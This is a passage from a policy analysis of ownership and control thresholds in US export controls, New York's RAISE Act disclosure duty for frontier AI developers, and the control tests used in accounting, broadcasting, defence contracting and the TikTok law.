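Under the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, Entity List restrictions apply automatically to any foreign company that listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, according to the Federal Register. The same threshold applies to companies owned by parties on BIS's list of military end users, or by people whom OFAC has blocked under certain sanctions programmes. BIS adopted OFAC's method for tracing ownership through chains of companies, according to Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025). Davis Polk notes that BIS has expressly adopted the treatment of a 50% stake in a company that owns 50% of another, but only infers that BIS would disregard a 49% link as OFAC does.

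The rule adds together stakes held by different listed parties. If two companies on the Entity List own 30% and 20% of a third, the rule covers it, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. The two owners need not know each other or act together. Stakes also add up across the three lists, which is stricter than OFAC's practice of keeping some kinds of sanctions separate. An ownership register, by contrast, would name a person behind the 30% stake but omit the one behind the 20% stake unless the owners had agreed to act jointly.

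In BIS's example of its 50 percent rule, listed owners A and B hold 35% and 15% of company C, which owns half of D. The rule covers both C and D, although A's share of D's value is 17.5% and B's is 7.5%. The strictest terms that apply to any of the listed owners apply to the whole company. Mondaq's *BIS expands impact of US export controls with 50 percent rule* points out that these terms can come from an owner with only 1%, provided the listed owners together own at least half.

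BIS's published FAQs confirm that its rule tests ownership, not control, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. A company on the Entity List that owns 40% of a firm does not bring that firm under the rule, even if it appoints the whole board. Exporters should still treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign and investigate further. The government committee that manages the Entity List can also add a firm below the ownership threshold by name, or exempt one above it.

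The rule's treatment of unknown stakes is more demanding than its percentage threshold. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must establish the percentage, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. BIS calls this situation Red Flag 29. A licence application has to name the listed owners, describe the exporter's research and explain why it did not establish the percentage. If BIS concludes that the stake is below half, it returns the application and tells the exporter that no licence is needed.

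Liability is strict, so an exporter who ships to a covered company without a licence breaks the rule even if it knows of no listed owner. Knowledge affects only the penalty. Exporters therefore have, in effect, a look-through duty to identify who owns the direct customer. Davis Polk read BIS's guidance as expecting exporters to collect ownership information in nearly every transaction. Customers with a small listed shareholder also have a reason to disclose their ownership, because it is much easier to trade with a company when the listed shareholder's stake is proven to be 10% than when it is unknown.

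The Affiliates Rule does not cover companies formed in the United States, even those wholly owned by a listed company. Since 2025, a Delaware reseller set up by a listed foreign company has also not had to tell the Treasury who owns it. Other export rules would still apply if the reseller sent chips or software abroad, but a supplier would have to find out about the parent some other way.

No firm count of the companies that the rule adds is available, though the law firm Winston & Strawn wrote of "many thousands". BIS estimated the paperwork instead, and its figures for the separate parts of the rule add up to about 260 extra licence applications a year, along with 35 requests for exemption. The rule could still add many thousands of companies, since an exporter can drop a doubtful customer without applying for anything, but the figures suggest that BIS expected few exporters to seek permission.

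### The suspension and what followed

The rule was in force for six weeks. On 10 November 2025 BIS suspended it for a year, which it expected to reduce licence applications by 245 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals. When the two governments extended the truce by two months, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

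The rule will then return unless BIS acts again. BIS has not yet considered the public comments it received in 2025, including any on whether the threshold should be lower than 50%. National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining chip, so the scheduled date is a poor guide to whether it will return. The rule was in force for only six weeks, and a temporary licence covered some joint ventures and some allied countries, so there is little experience of how exporters cope with it.

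Lawyers disagree about what applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) tells exporters that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. This is doubtful, because BIS's 2025 notice suspended all the changes made by the Affiliates Rule, including Red Flag 29. Older guidance on suspicious customers still applies, as does OFAC's separate 50 percent rule. An exporter who learns that a listed company owns 60% of a customer would be unwise to ignore it, even if the customer is not automatically restricted today.

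BIS has since used a different test for access to AI chips. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide substantial computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An ultimate parent is the firm in a corporate group that no other firm controls. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

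A headquarters test covers companies that the Affiliates Rule would miss, such as a Singapore subsidiary and its Chinese parent when neither is on any list. But a Singapore company owned equally by a US firm and a Chinese firm on such a list may have no ultimate parent in China, while the Affiliates Rule would cover it. Suppliers also need to look beyond the parent's address, because BIS expects records of whether people from the named countries directly or indirectly own or control a data centre's customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Because the rule also covers access through an intermediary, a data centre that sells computing power to a reseller has reason to ask about the reseller's customers as well as its owners.

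The November rule removed a classification for AI model weights that the previous administration had created and the current one had declined to enforce. Export controls on the chain now apply mainly to chips and the computing power they provide.

### Stakes just below a line

Two well-known deals left an owner's stake just below a legal threshold. When a new joint venture took over TikTok's US business in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9% of it. The app law's threshold is 20%, and it adds together the stakes of all owners from the named countries, so another Chinese investor with 0.1% would have brought the total to the threshold. The Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska reduced his stake in the energy and metals group En+ from about 70% to just under 45%, and OFAC took the group off its sanctions list in January 2019.

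Both owners openly reduced their stakes at the request of the governments involved, by about as much as they had to. The deals show that large owners plan around a published percentage, but they don't show how much influence an owner keeps afterwards. OFAC evidently thought the percentage was not enough by itself, because the En+ agreement also restricted Deripaska's votes and changed the board.

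Avoiding disclosure by keeping a stake below the threshold is harder to measure, because a register that records only people above 25% doesn't show how many hold 24.9%. Private companies in the UK also file lists of all their shareholders, so a researcher could look for an unusual number just under 25%. The results would need careful interpretation. Four founders who split a company equally each hold exactly 25%, so their shares don't put them on the UK register even if they aren't trying to avoid it, while the EU's "25% or more" would include all four. Someone who had divided a stake among relatives or nominees would appear in the lists as several small holders.

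BIS's case for the Affiliates Rule has a similar weakness. BIS warned that under the old approach, people could form new companies to get around the Entity List, and some such companies very likely exist. But it did not estimate how common they are, so both the rule's benefit and the number of companies it covers are uncertain.

### The case for lower lines

A lower threshold would identify more people with real influence. In a company with scattered shareholders, a 15% stake can be the largest and can decide most votes. A lower threshold would also make it harder to hide a stake by dividing it among friendly holders. Hiding a 60% interest takes three holders if the threshold is 25%, but seven if it is 10%.

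Lowering the threshold adds more work when a seller has to trace ownership through several layers. At most four holders can each own 25% or more of a company, and at most ten can each own 10% or more. A seller that had to trace every such holder through three layers of companies could end up with as many as 64 names at 25% and 1,000 at 10%. Few companies come close to that, but a reseller with thousands of small customers would still have to check each one. Under a prohibition, a lower threshold would also cut off more firms in which the restricted party has no real say. BIS gave ease of compliance as a reason for staying at 50%, since exporters already had systems for OFAC's rule.

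Risk-based rules are meant to concentrate the extra work where it is most useful. The Financial Action Task Force expects countries to set their ownership threshold according to risk, at no more than 25%. The EU regulation lets the European Commission lower the threshold for higher-risk types of company, normally to 15% or less. The Affiliates Rule takes a milder approach in its warnings about minority stakes, which call for investigation but don't impose an automatic ban. The drawback is that a company may not know which threshold applies to it until an authority has classified its business, and an exporter that sees a 30% stake has to decide for itself how much investigation is enough.

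There is a fairly strong case for a lower threshold in reports that only identify owners, at least for firms that sell access to the most capable models, because an unnecessary name on a report does limited harm. For prohibitions, a 50% threshold with a duty to investigate smaller stakes seems the better compromise.

If the law only multiplied stakes, lowering the threshold would achieve little in a long chain of companies. Two more holding companies at 51% would reduce X's stake in R from 13.3% to 3.5%, below even the threshold for US securities filings, and X could still appoint everyone who runs R. Counting each majority stake as 100% prevents owners from using extra companies to get under the threshold, wherever it is set, and takes less work than asking every company about its 5% shareholders.

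## What frontier AI laws require developers to report about their owners

From 1 January 2027, New York will require the largest frontier developers to tell the state who owns them. The requirement is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. California's frontier AI law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models have no such requirement.

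Section 1428 requires publicly traded developers to name far fewer owners than private ones. The filing has no place to list the cloud companies and resellers that supply the model, whether the developer is private or publicly traded.

### The duty in section 1428

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a firm that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue therefore files nothing, whoever owns it, unless its affiliates' revenue brings the total above $500 million.

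Under subdivision 1 of the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay a share of the costs of the supervising office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services.

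Subdivision 3 sets out what the statement must contain. The developer gives every name it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts for officials. It also lists owners, under a rule that depends on whether shares trade publicly:

- If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the list covers everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, and those who did so in the past five years but no longer do.
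- If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only those who own 50% or more.

The statute requires a list of owners' names but does not require the size of each stake or the rights attached to it. If an investor in a private developer went from 6% to 45%, the list would not change. The developer also does not have to report which models it has, where their weights are, or which other firms run them.

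Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the frontier model passes to someone else or the reported information changes materially. Subdivision 2 doesn't define a material change or set a deadline for reporting one. A licence doesn't ordinarily transfer ownership of the model, so a developer could license a full copy of the weights to a cloud company without having to renew early.

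The office can fine a firm $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information, after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest developer covered. The attorney general can seek much larger penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, when a large developer fails to transmit a "compliant document" that the Act requires. An ownership statement seems to fit that description, and under subdivision 5 the daily fine is added to any other penalties. A spokeswoman gave no details of what the state would do about firms that fail to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

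### Terms without definitions

The Act's list of defined terms, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), includes "affiliate", "deploy" and "person", but not "beneficially own", "ultimate parent" or "operate". Yet the meanings of "beneficially own" and "ultimate parent" determine whose names a developer has to file.

Beneficial ownership has no single meaning that could fill the gap. In US securities law it depends on the power to vote or sell shares, but in everyday use a beneficial owner can be whoever gets the profits. Suppose a venture fund holds 12% of a private developer, and a wealthy family supplied half of the fund's money. Under the securities-law meaning, the developer would name the fund or its manager, while under the everyday meaning it would name the family, whose share of the developer comes to 6%. Since the statute accepts "persons or entities", most developers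 will probably name only the fund.

The definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so shareholders who coordinate could count as one owner and reach a threshold together. The definition also ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that a government is not a person. This makes little difference for current holders, because their list also covers entities. The list of former holders covers only "persons", so a foreign ministry that directly held a 10% stake and sold it last year may not have to be listed. A state-owned investment company probably would, since the definition includes companies.

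The rule for private firms and the rule for listed firms can both apply to the same developer, because each depends on the status of the developer or of its ultimate parent, and many developers are private subsidiaries of listed parents. The section doesn't specify which rule then prevails. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats them as alternatives, which is almost certainly what the legislature intended, but the literal text would require both lists.

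### Whether a licensee has to file

Subdivision 1 binds large frontier developers, but Subdivision 5, which sets the daily fine, applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in New York without a current disclosure on file. Birch, the invented cloud company that runs Alder's model under licence, appears to both deploy and operate the model. Under the Act's definition, a firm deploys a frontier model when it gives outsiders access so that they can use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software, which is close to what a cloud platform sells. "Operate" in its ordinary sense covers running the model on Birch's machines.

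A broad interpretation would therefore require Birch to file its own statement, but it fits poorly with the rest of the section. Subdivision 5 refers to a disclosure filed "as required by this section", and the section requires only large frontier developers to file. The statement has entries for the developer and its owners but none for a licensee. The Act also never defines a "large frontier model", so the phrase looks more like careless drafting than an attempt to cover a new group of firms.

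On a narrower interpretation, Birch would have nothing to file but could be fined for running Alder's model while Alder had no statement on file. This would give the words "any person" some effect and give cloud companies a reason to check the state's list of filers before hosting a model. But the fine accrues for each day that "the entity fails to file", which makes sense only for a firm that had a duty to file.

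The section probably does not apply to Birch. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies which only use, deploy, license or host other firms' models are not frontier developers, and Davis Polk describes the daily penalty as applying to large frontier developers. But neither firm discusses the words "any person", and no court has yet interpreted them.

A licensee could become a frontier developer by training the model further. The computing power counted in deciding whether a model is a frontier model includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so Birch would have to use more than 10^26 operations of its own, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* is more cautious and advises firms that fine-tune or materially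 modify models to examine their position closely.

Some licensees have to file anyway because they also train frontier models. Google, which develops Gemini, sells Claude through its cloud. Subdivision 1 forbids a large frontier developer from deploying "a frontier model" without a current statement. The model need not be the developer's own, so Google needs a statement to offer either Gemini or Claude in New York. But that statement would list Google's owners and include nothing about Claude.

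### Who can read the filings

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. No provision requires it to publish the names of their owners or forbids it from doing so. The exclusion of contact details is some evidence that the drafters expected the office to publish more of the statement than the developer's name, since a list of names alone would hardly have needed that exclusion.

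Anyone who wants the owners' names could also request them under New York's public-records law. The Act's text, from the New York State Senate, exempts safety incident reports and assessments of the risks of internal model use from such requests, but not ownership statements. General exceptions for personal privacy and commercially harmful disclosures would still apply, and a private developer might use them to keep an investor's name out of the released copy. Even so, ownership statements are more open to the public than filings in the state's register of foreign LLCs, which are confidential by law.

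The Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and told large developers to register by 1 January. National Law Review's advice on registration covers access to the portal, authority to act for the developer and filing dates. It does not explain how to calculate an owner's stake or what to do when a private developer has a listed parent.

The department could settle most of these questions without new legislation. Under subdivision 2, the statement must contain all the information the office requires, so the form could include ownership percentages, voting rights and the people behind investment funds. Section 1429 also lets the office make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might use these powers to ask which firms hold copies of the weights, though a developer could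 object that a section about its owners doesn't extend to its licensees.

Checking the answers will take staff. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that DIGIT had just made its first full-time hire, that more would follow, and that existing department staff were already at work. Few companies have trained a frontier model and earn this much, so even a small office could compare each statement with public records. Private stakes would be harder to check because they leave few such records.

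### Applying the section to four developers

OpenAI is the simplest case for as long as it stays private. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, held about 26%. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, reported that it held about 11% at the end of that year. Share sales since then will have changed these figures, but all three holders should still be above 5%, so OpenAI would have to name them. The list would show the state that these are large owners, but not that the Foundation appoints the board.

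It is harder to tell which owners Anthropic must report, because it has listed its shares and has an unusual structure. Amazon's and Google's stakes were both far below 50% before the listing. The co-founders' company has a bare majority of the votes on general matters but no economic rights, so Anthropic has to name it if an "interest" means votes. If an "interest" means a share of Anthropic's value, there may be no owner to report.

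A third possible outcome is that the co-founders' company is Anthropic's ultimate parent. Anthropic would then have a closely held parent, and the 5% rule would apply despite the listing. Anthropic would have to name Amazon and Google if their stakes are still large enough, as well as past holders, including the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose estate sold a stake of roughly 8% in 2024. A good argument against this interpretation is that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a company that can't choose the board would be an unusual parent. Still, whether Anthropic has to list several names or none could depend on a definition that the legislature left out.

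xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX's revenue now counts towards the $500 million test, because a firm that controls the developer is an affiliate. What xAI must report about its owners depends on SpaceX's status when it files. With a private parent, xAI would have to list every holder of 5% or more, including Elon Musk. With a publicly traded parent, the threshold would be 50%, and Musk's position would again turn on the meaning of "interest". Before the merger he reportedly had about 42% of SpaceX's equity and about 79% of its votes.

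Google is wholly owned by Alphabet, which is publicly traded. Google's statement would name Alphabet and any holding company between the two, which would give the state no new information. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of its votes, but neither holds half alone. The statement would name them only if the office traced voting power up through Alphabet and treated the two as acting in concert. Read literally, the section would also apply the 5% rule, because Google itself has a single shareholder. The list might then include large fund managers with shares in Alphabet, although the department is unlikely to want this.

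### What a stock-market listing removes

When a developer lists its shares, the ownership threshold in its state filing rises from 5% to 50% and the filing no longer names past owners. Federal securities law requires public disclosure of much of the information left out. Holders of more than 5% who may seek influence over the company file Schedule 13D, which covers their purpose, the source of their money and any agreements about the shares. Passive investors can use a shorter form. The company's annual proxy statement, which it sends to shareholders before they vote, also lists the 5% holders and the stakes of its directors and senior managers.

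The table compares the filings for several kinds of owner, assuming a developer without a parent.

| Owner | State filing, private developer | State filing, listed developer | Federal filings, listed developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of shares, with votes | Named | Named | Named, with percentage |
| 27% of shares, with votes | Named | Not named | Named, with percentage |
| 9% of shares, without votes | Named, if an "interest" can be purely economic | Not named | May not appear |
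| Sold an 8% stake three years ago | Named | Not named | No list of past owners |

The public can learn more about a large voting stake after a developer lists on a stock exchange. Anyone can then look up the holder's name and percentage online, whereas a private developer's statement contains only names and the office may not release it. New York officials can also consult the federal filings, so they lose little information from the high state threshold in these cases.

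The third row is the most important for frontier AI, because developers have sold large stakes to the cloud companies that distribute their models. The federal 5% rule does not apply to classes of non-voting shares. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold a class with almost no votes, and if the securities regulator treats it as non-voting, the partners may not have to report those holdings. Amazon or Google could then have a stake worth tens of billions of dollars that appears in neither Anthropic's state filing nor a federal report of large shareholders. The public could still learn about the stakes, because Anthropic described the class when it listed and the investors' own accounts give some idea of what their holdings are worth.

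Missing information about past owners affects investigations into older events. An investigator might want to know who could influence a developer when it trained a model in 2024. A private developer's five-year list of owners would give part of the answer, as would the old federal filings of a company that has been public for years. A newly listed company has no such filings, and its listing documents focus on its current owners.

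New York could recover most of this ownership information through a rule requiring listed developers to attach the table of 5% holders they already prepare for their proxy statements. This would take almost no work. Requiring them to also report large non-voting stakes and their owners in the five years before listing would cover the rest.

### California, Illinois and the EU

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. One remaining difference is the RAISE Act's ownership statement, which Davis Polk notes SB 53 doesn't require.

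SB 53 refers to affiliates only to add up revenue. Like New York's law, it classes a developer as large if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Both laws define an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, but neither defines "controlling".

This leaves a difficult judgement to the developer. Suppose a company with $200 million in revenue has trained a frontier model. A cloud company owns 40% of the developer, appoints two of its seven directors and supplies all its computing power. If this amounts to control, the cloud company's revenue makes the developer large, and it must publish a safety framework. Otherwise, it has only the lighter duties. The developer has to work out who controls it to know which duties apply, but SB 53 does not require it to report the answer.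 In New York, whether the state receives any ownership statement also depends on this judgement.

Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to California's, with independent audits of safety compliance added. That would suggest a similarly limited use of affiliates. Neither The Paypers nor Infobae mentions an ownership filing in Illinois, but both cover the law so briefly that this is only weak evidence that none is required. An audit of safety compliance would not ordinarily examine a developer's shareholders unless the statute required the auditor to check ownership.

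The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and give information to firms that build on the model. A provider must also notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. These duties establish which company is responsible for a model, and the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice has an entry for the provider's legal name, but none of the duties requires a list of shareholders. The Commission can demand further information that it needs to judge compliance, which might in a particular case include who controls the provider, but providers do not have to report this routinely.

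New York is thus the only one of these jurisdictions known to require a company to report its owners specifically because it is a frontier developer. That requirement may not last, because President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers warn that the New York and California laws could both be prime targets. If a challenge struck down only New York's Act, California's would still impose most of the same safety duties, but not the ownership statement.

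### The 2023 order on model weights

The US government once required developers to report a different kind of ownership, that of their model weights. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry. The order covered companies developing, or intending to develop, the most capable "dual-use foundation models", with an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for most models. These companies had to tell the federal government about their training, their safety tests, the "ownership and possession" of the model weights, and how they protected those weights from theft.

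A developer can own a model's weights while a cloud company holds a copy, and the cloud company can run and alter the model even if its contract forbids this. A report of who holds the weights would therefore identify some of the firms with practical power over a deployed model, which a list of shareholders can't do. The report would not cover resellers or deployers that reach the model through an API, because they don't hold the weights.

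In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to turn the order's demands into quarterly reporting. It had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Any reports companies had already made went to the government, not the public, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were.

For the invented firms, the two duties would produce almost entirely different reports. Section 1428 would require Alder to name its large shareholders but not Birch, even though Birch runs a full copy of the model. The 2023 order would have required Alder to report that Birch possessed the weights, but not who owned either firm.

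## How rules detect control that rests on contract

Dunmore's 70% stake makes its power over Cedar clear, but Birch's power over Alder's model comes from a licence, which has no such percentage. To find out what Birch can do with the model, an official has to read the agreement and may need an engineer to explain it.

Firms usually keep such agreements secret because the prices and technical terms would help competitors. An agreement can also split control so that no firm appears to have it. Alder might decide when to retrain the model, Birch might choose which filters to run, and a lender might have to approve spending on new computers. Some of these powers may go unused for years. If Alder can withdraw the model after a breach, that threat may influence Birch every day, but someone who looks only for past orders will miss it. The two firms can also change their terms quickly, and they don't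 have to file an ownership report because no shares change hands.

US securities law recognises control that comes from a contract "or otherwise". Accountants, broadcasting regulators, defence officials, Congress and the British sanctions authorities use very different methods to identify such control in particular companies.

### Accounting: who directs the activities that matter

A company that controls another has to include the other's assets, debts and profits in its own accounts. Otherwise it could hide losses in a business that it ran but did not own. The international standard, IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10*, defines control by three elements: power over the other business, exposure to returns that vary with its performance, and the ability to use the power to affect those returns. An accountant applies the standard roughly as follows:

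1. Work out which of the business's activities most affect its returns.
2. Find out who can direct those activities now, through votes, contracts or other rights.
3. Check whether that party gains or loses as the returns change.
4. Check whether it acts for itself or as an agent, like a fund manager who works for a fee.

Accountants must reassess who controls a company whenever the relevant facts change, according to the guide *Consolidated Financial Statements (IFRS 10)*. A rewritten contract can therefore change who has control even if the shareholders stay the same. Power counts even if it is unused, as long as its holder could use it now. Rights that only protect their holder, such as a lender's right to seize assets after a default, do not count as power.

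The first step deals with split powers. GlobalFinX's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* describes a biotech business in which one party controls research and another controls marketing once a product is approved. The accountant must judge which phase has the greater effect on returns, and whoever directs that phase has power over the business. But if the two parties can act only together, neither controls the business or includes it in full in its accounts. That result is sensible for accounts but would be a poor one for a report on who can stop a deployed model, because either party could block a decision.

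US accounting rules have a special test for a "variable interest entity" (VIE), broadly a business whose shareholders have put in too little money to support it or lack real power over it. A company must include a VIE in its accounts if it directs the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance and bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant.

Chinese internet companies made the term "variable interest entity" well known. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet services, so foreign investors typically buy shares in a Cayman Islands company that owns a subsidiary in China. A separate operating company holds the Chinese licences and belongs on paper to Chinese citizens, often the founders. Contracts give the subsidiary most of the operating company's profits as service fees, the right to vote the citizens' shares by proxy, a security interest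 in those shares and an option to buy them. The Cayman company reports the whole business as its own in its accounts, although the operating company's share register lists only the citizens.

Control that rests on contract can end without a sale. In early 2011 Alibaba terminated the contracts through which it controlled its payments business, Alipay, whose shares had already moved to a company owned mainly by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Alibaba then removed Alipay from its accounts. It said that Chinese licensing rules required the change. Yahoo, then a large shareholder in Alibaba, said it learned of the change only afterwards, which Alibaba disputed. The loss of control was recorded correctly under the accounting rules, but nobody could have learned of it in advance from the accounts, because they describe a period that has already ended.

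The accounting rules also miss parties that have influence but little money at stake. A firm backed by China's internet regulator has a board seat and a 1% stake in Douyin Information Services, which owns TikTok's core technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026). One seat and 1% of the profits would not normally make the regulator a controller under either set of accounting rules, even if the other directors gave its views great weight.

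### Broadcasting: who fills the airtime

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how many broadcast stations one company can own. A company at the limit could leave a station's licence with another firm and supply the programmes itself under a time brokerage agreement. Under such an agreement, the licensee sells blocks of airtime to a broker, which supplies the programmes and sells the advertising in them, according to a 2014 FCC order (available on govinfo).

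The FCC has long set its threshold at 15% of weekly airtime. Under a 1996 version of the radio rules, also on govinfo, a company with an interest in one station that brokered more than 15% of the time on another station nearby counted as having an interest in the second station too, regardless of where it got its programmes. Anyone with a programme schedule can check whether a broker exceeds the threshold. For a station on air all day, 15% is 25.2 hours a week, so a broker would exceed it by filling four hours a day but not three and a half.

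The two firms also had to sign a written agreement in which the licensee certified that it kept ultimate control of the station. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required stations to disclose certain brokerage contracts above the 15% threshold but let them black out confidential terms, so a reader could see that the agreement existed and what it covered without learning the price.

A firm can influence a station by financing it as well as by buying its airtime. In 1999 the FCC extended the brokerage rule to television and adopted an "equity/debt plus" test (Federal Register, 1999). The test counts an investor whose shares and loans together exceed 33% of a station's total assets, if the investor also supplies more than 15% of the station's programmes or has a countable interest in another media outlet in the same market. Loans alone do not meet the test, but a firm that both finances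 a station and supplies its programmes has two kinds of leverage.

Advertising was harder to classify. Under a joint sales agreement, a broker sells a station's advertising, sets the prices and may hire the sales staff, but it does not choose the programmes. The FCC's 2014 order counted certain television agreements of this kind as ownership interests, but the agency reversed that decision in 2017. Stations could easily calculate the percentage throughout, but they could not predict which activities the FCC would apply it to.

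The law also forbids anyone to transfer control of a licence without the FCC's consent. The FCC decides whether a transfer has happened in practice by looking at who controls a station's programming, staff and finances, whatever the contract says. In March 2024 it proposed fines of about $1.8 million against Nexstar, a large owner of television stations, and Mission Broadcasting, which held the licence for WPIX in New York. The FCC alleged that Nexstar was running WPIX under its agreements with Mission, which Nexstar disputed. Mission had acquired the station more than three years earlier, so even a regulator that can demand documents may take years to reach a view.

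### Defence contracting: contracts, debts and revenue

American companies that want access to classified information must tell the government about their foreign connections on Standard Form 328. The form starts with shares but most of its questions concern other sources of influence. The Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025) asks nine questions:

| Question | Subject | Answer "yes" at |
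| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Foreign ownership of any class of the company's shares or capital | 5% |
| 2 | The company's own stakes in foreign businesses | 10% |
| 3 | Foreign directors or managers | Any |
| 4 | Foreign power to choose directors or managers, or to direct any decision | Any, even if unused |
| 5 | Contracts, understandings or other arrangements with foreign persons | Any |
| 6 | Debts or obligations to foreign persons | Any |
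| 7 | Revenue or income from foreign persons | 5% from one, or 15% in total |
| 8 | Managers who also work for or represent foreign persons | Any |
| 9 | Anything else that could give a foreign person control or influence affecting government information or contracts | Any |

The revenue question has become stricter. NRC's *Standard Form 328*, an older edition held by the US nuclear regulator, set the threshold for total revenue from foreign sources at 30%. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a February 2026 edition as current. Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, a guide for defence employers, reports that this edition keeps the nine questions and the 5% and 15% thresholds.

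A company must support each "yes" with documents. For question 5, it must name the foreign party and describe the relationship, including how long it has lasted and how much income it brings in. The instructions expressly mention resellers, service providers and agreements to share technology. The company must also state whether a foreign party supplies software used in government work. If it has many small foreign contracts, it can often give totals by country instead, provided the contracts are unrelated to defence and bring in less than 5% of its income. The company must make reasonable efforts to know its business partners but does not have to ask every customer whether they are foreign.

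Answers to Question 6 would reveal the lender that was hard to classify under the Treasury's ownership rules. The borrower must explain any terms that let an outsider take over its operations and state what stake the lender would get if the debt were converted into shares.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reviews the answers. It can clear a company with foreign ties if the company accepts limits on those ties, ranging from a board resolution to a proxy agreement that gives the foreign owner's votes to US citizens. The form doesn't need to define control precisely, because an official decides whether the facts it collects amount to control.

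The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average to fill in. Jones treats this as a minimum for a company with real foreign ownership, which has to attach shareholder agreements and organisation charts. The reviews are probably the larger burden. According to Jones, DCSA told congressional auditors in 2023 that it had the resources to oversee only about 25 to 30% of cleared companies as required.

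In May 2026 the Department of Defense proposed to use the form for contracts above $5 million even if no classified information is involved. Contractors would have to keep their answers current for the life of the contract. The department estimates in the Federal Register that this would affect 37,740 companies, a figure based on assumed numbers of bidders and subcontractors. Purchases of ordinary commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior official found a risk to national security. Much of the military's access to AI models could fall within that exemption, since developers and cloud providers sell the same services to everyone.

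The main obstacle to using the form more widely is the word "foreign" in almost every question. If Birch is an American company with American owners, Alder can answer "no" to all nine questions even if Birch provides most of Alder's revenue and holds a full copy of Alder's model.

### The app law: ties that survive a sale

The US app law behind the TikTok sale has a 20% ownership test and a separate control test with no percentage. The control test covers anyone "subject to the direction or control" of a company from China or another country the law names, or of a company at least 20% owned by owners from those countries. It could therefore cover a company that has no Chinese shareholders.

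The president must determine that a sale ends the foreign control and also rules out any "operational relationship" between the app's US business and its former affiliates, according to the Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps*. The Act gives two examples: cooperation in running a content recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. The Act is the only one of the five sets of rules that treats a technical link between two companies as a problem in itself.

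ByteDance owns 19.9% of the TikTok venture, so the venture passes the ownership test. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together hold 45%, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder, as the research firm Trivium China (2026) points out. Most directors are American, but ByteDance is represented on the board, according to the think tank FDD (2026).

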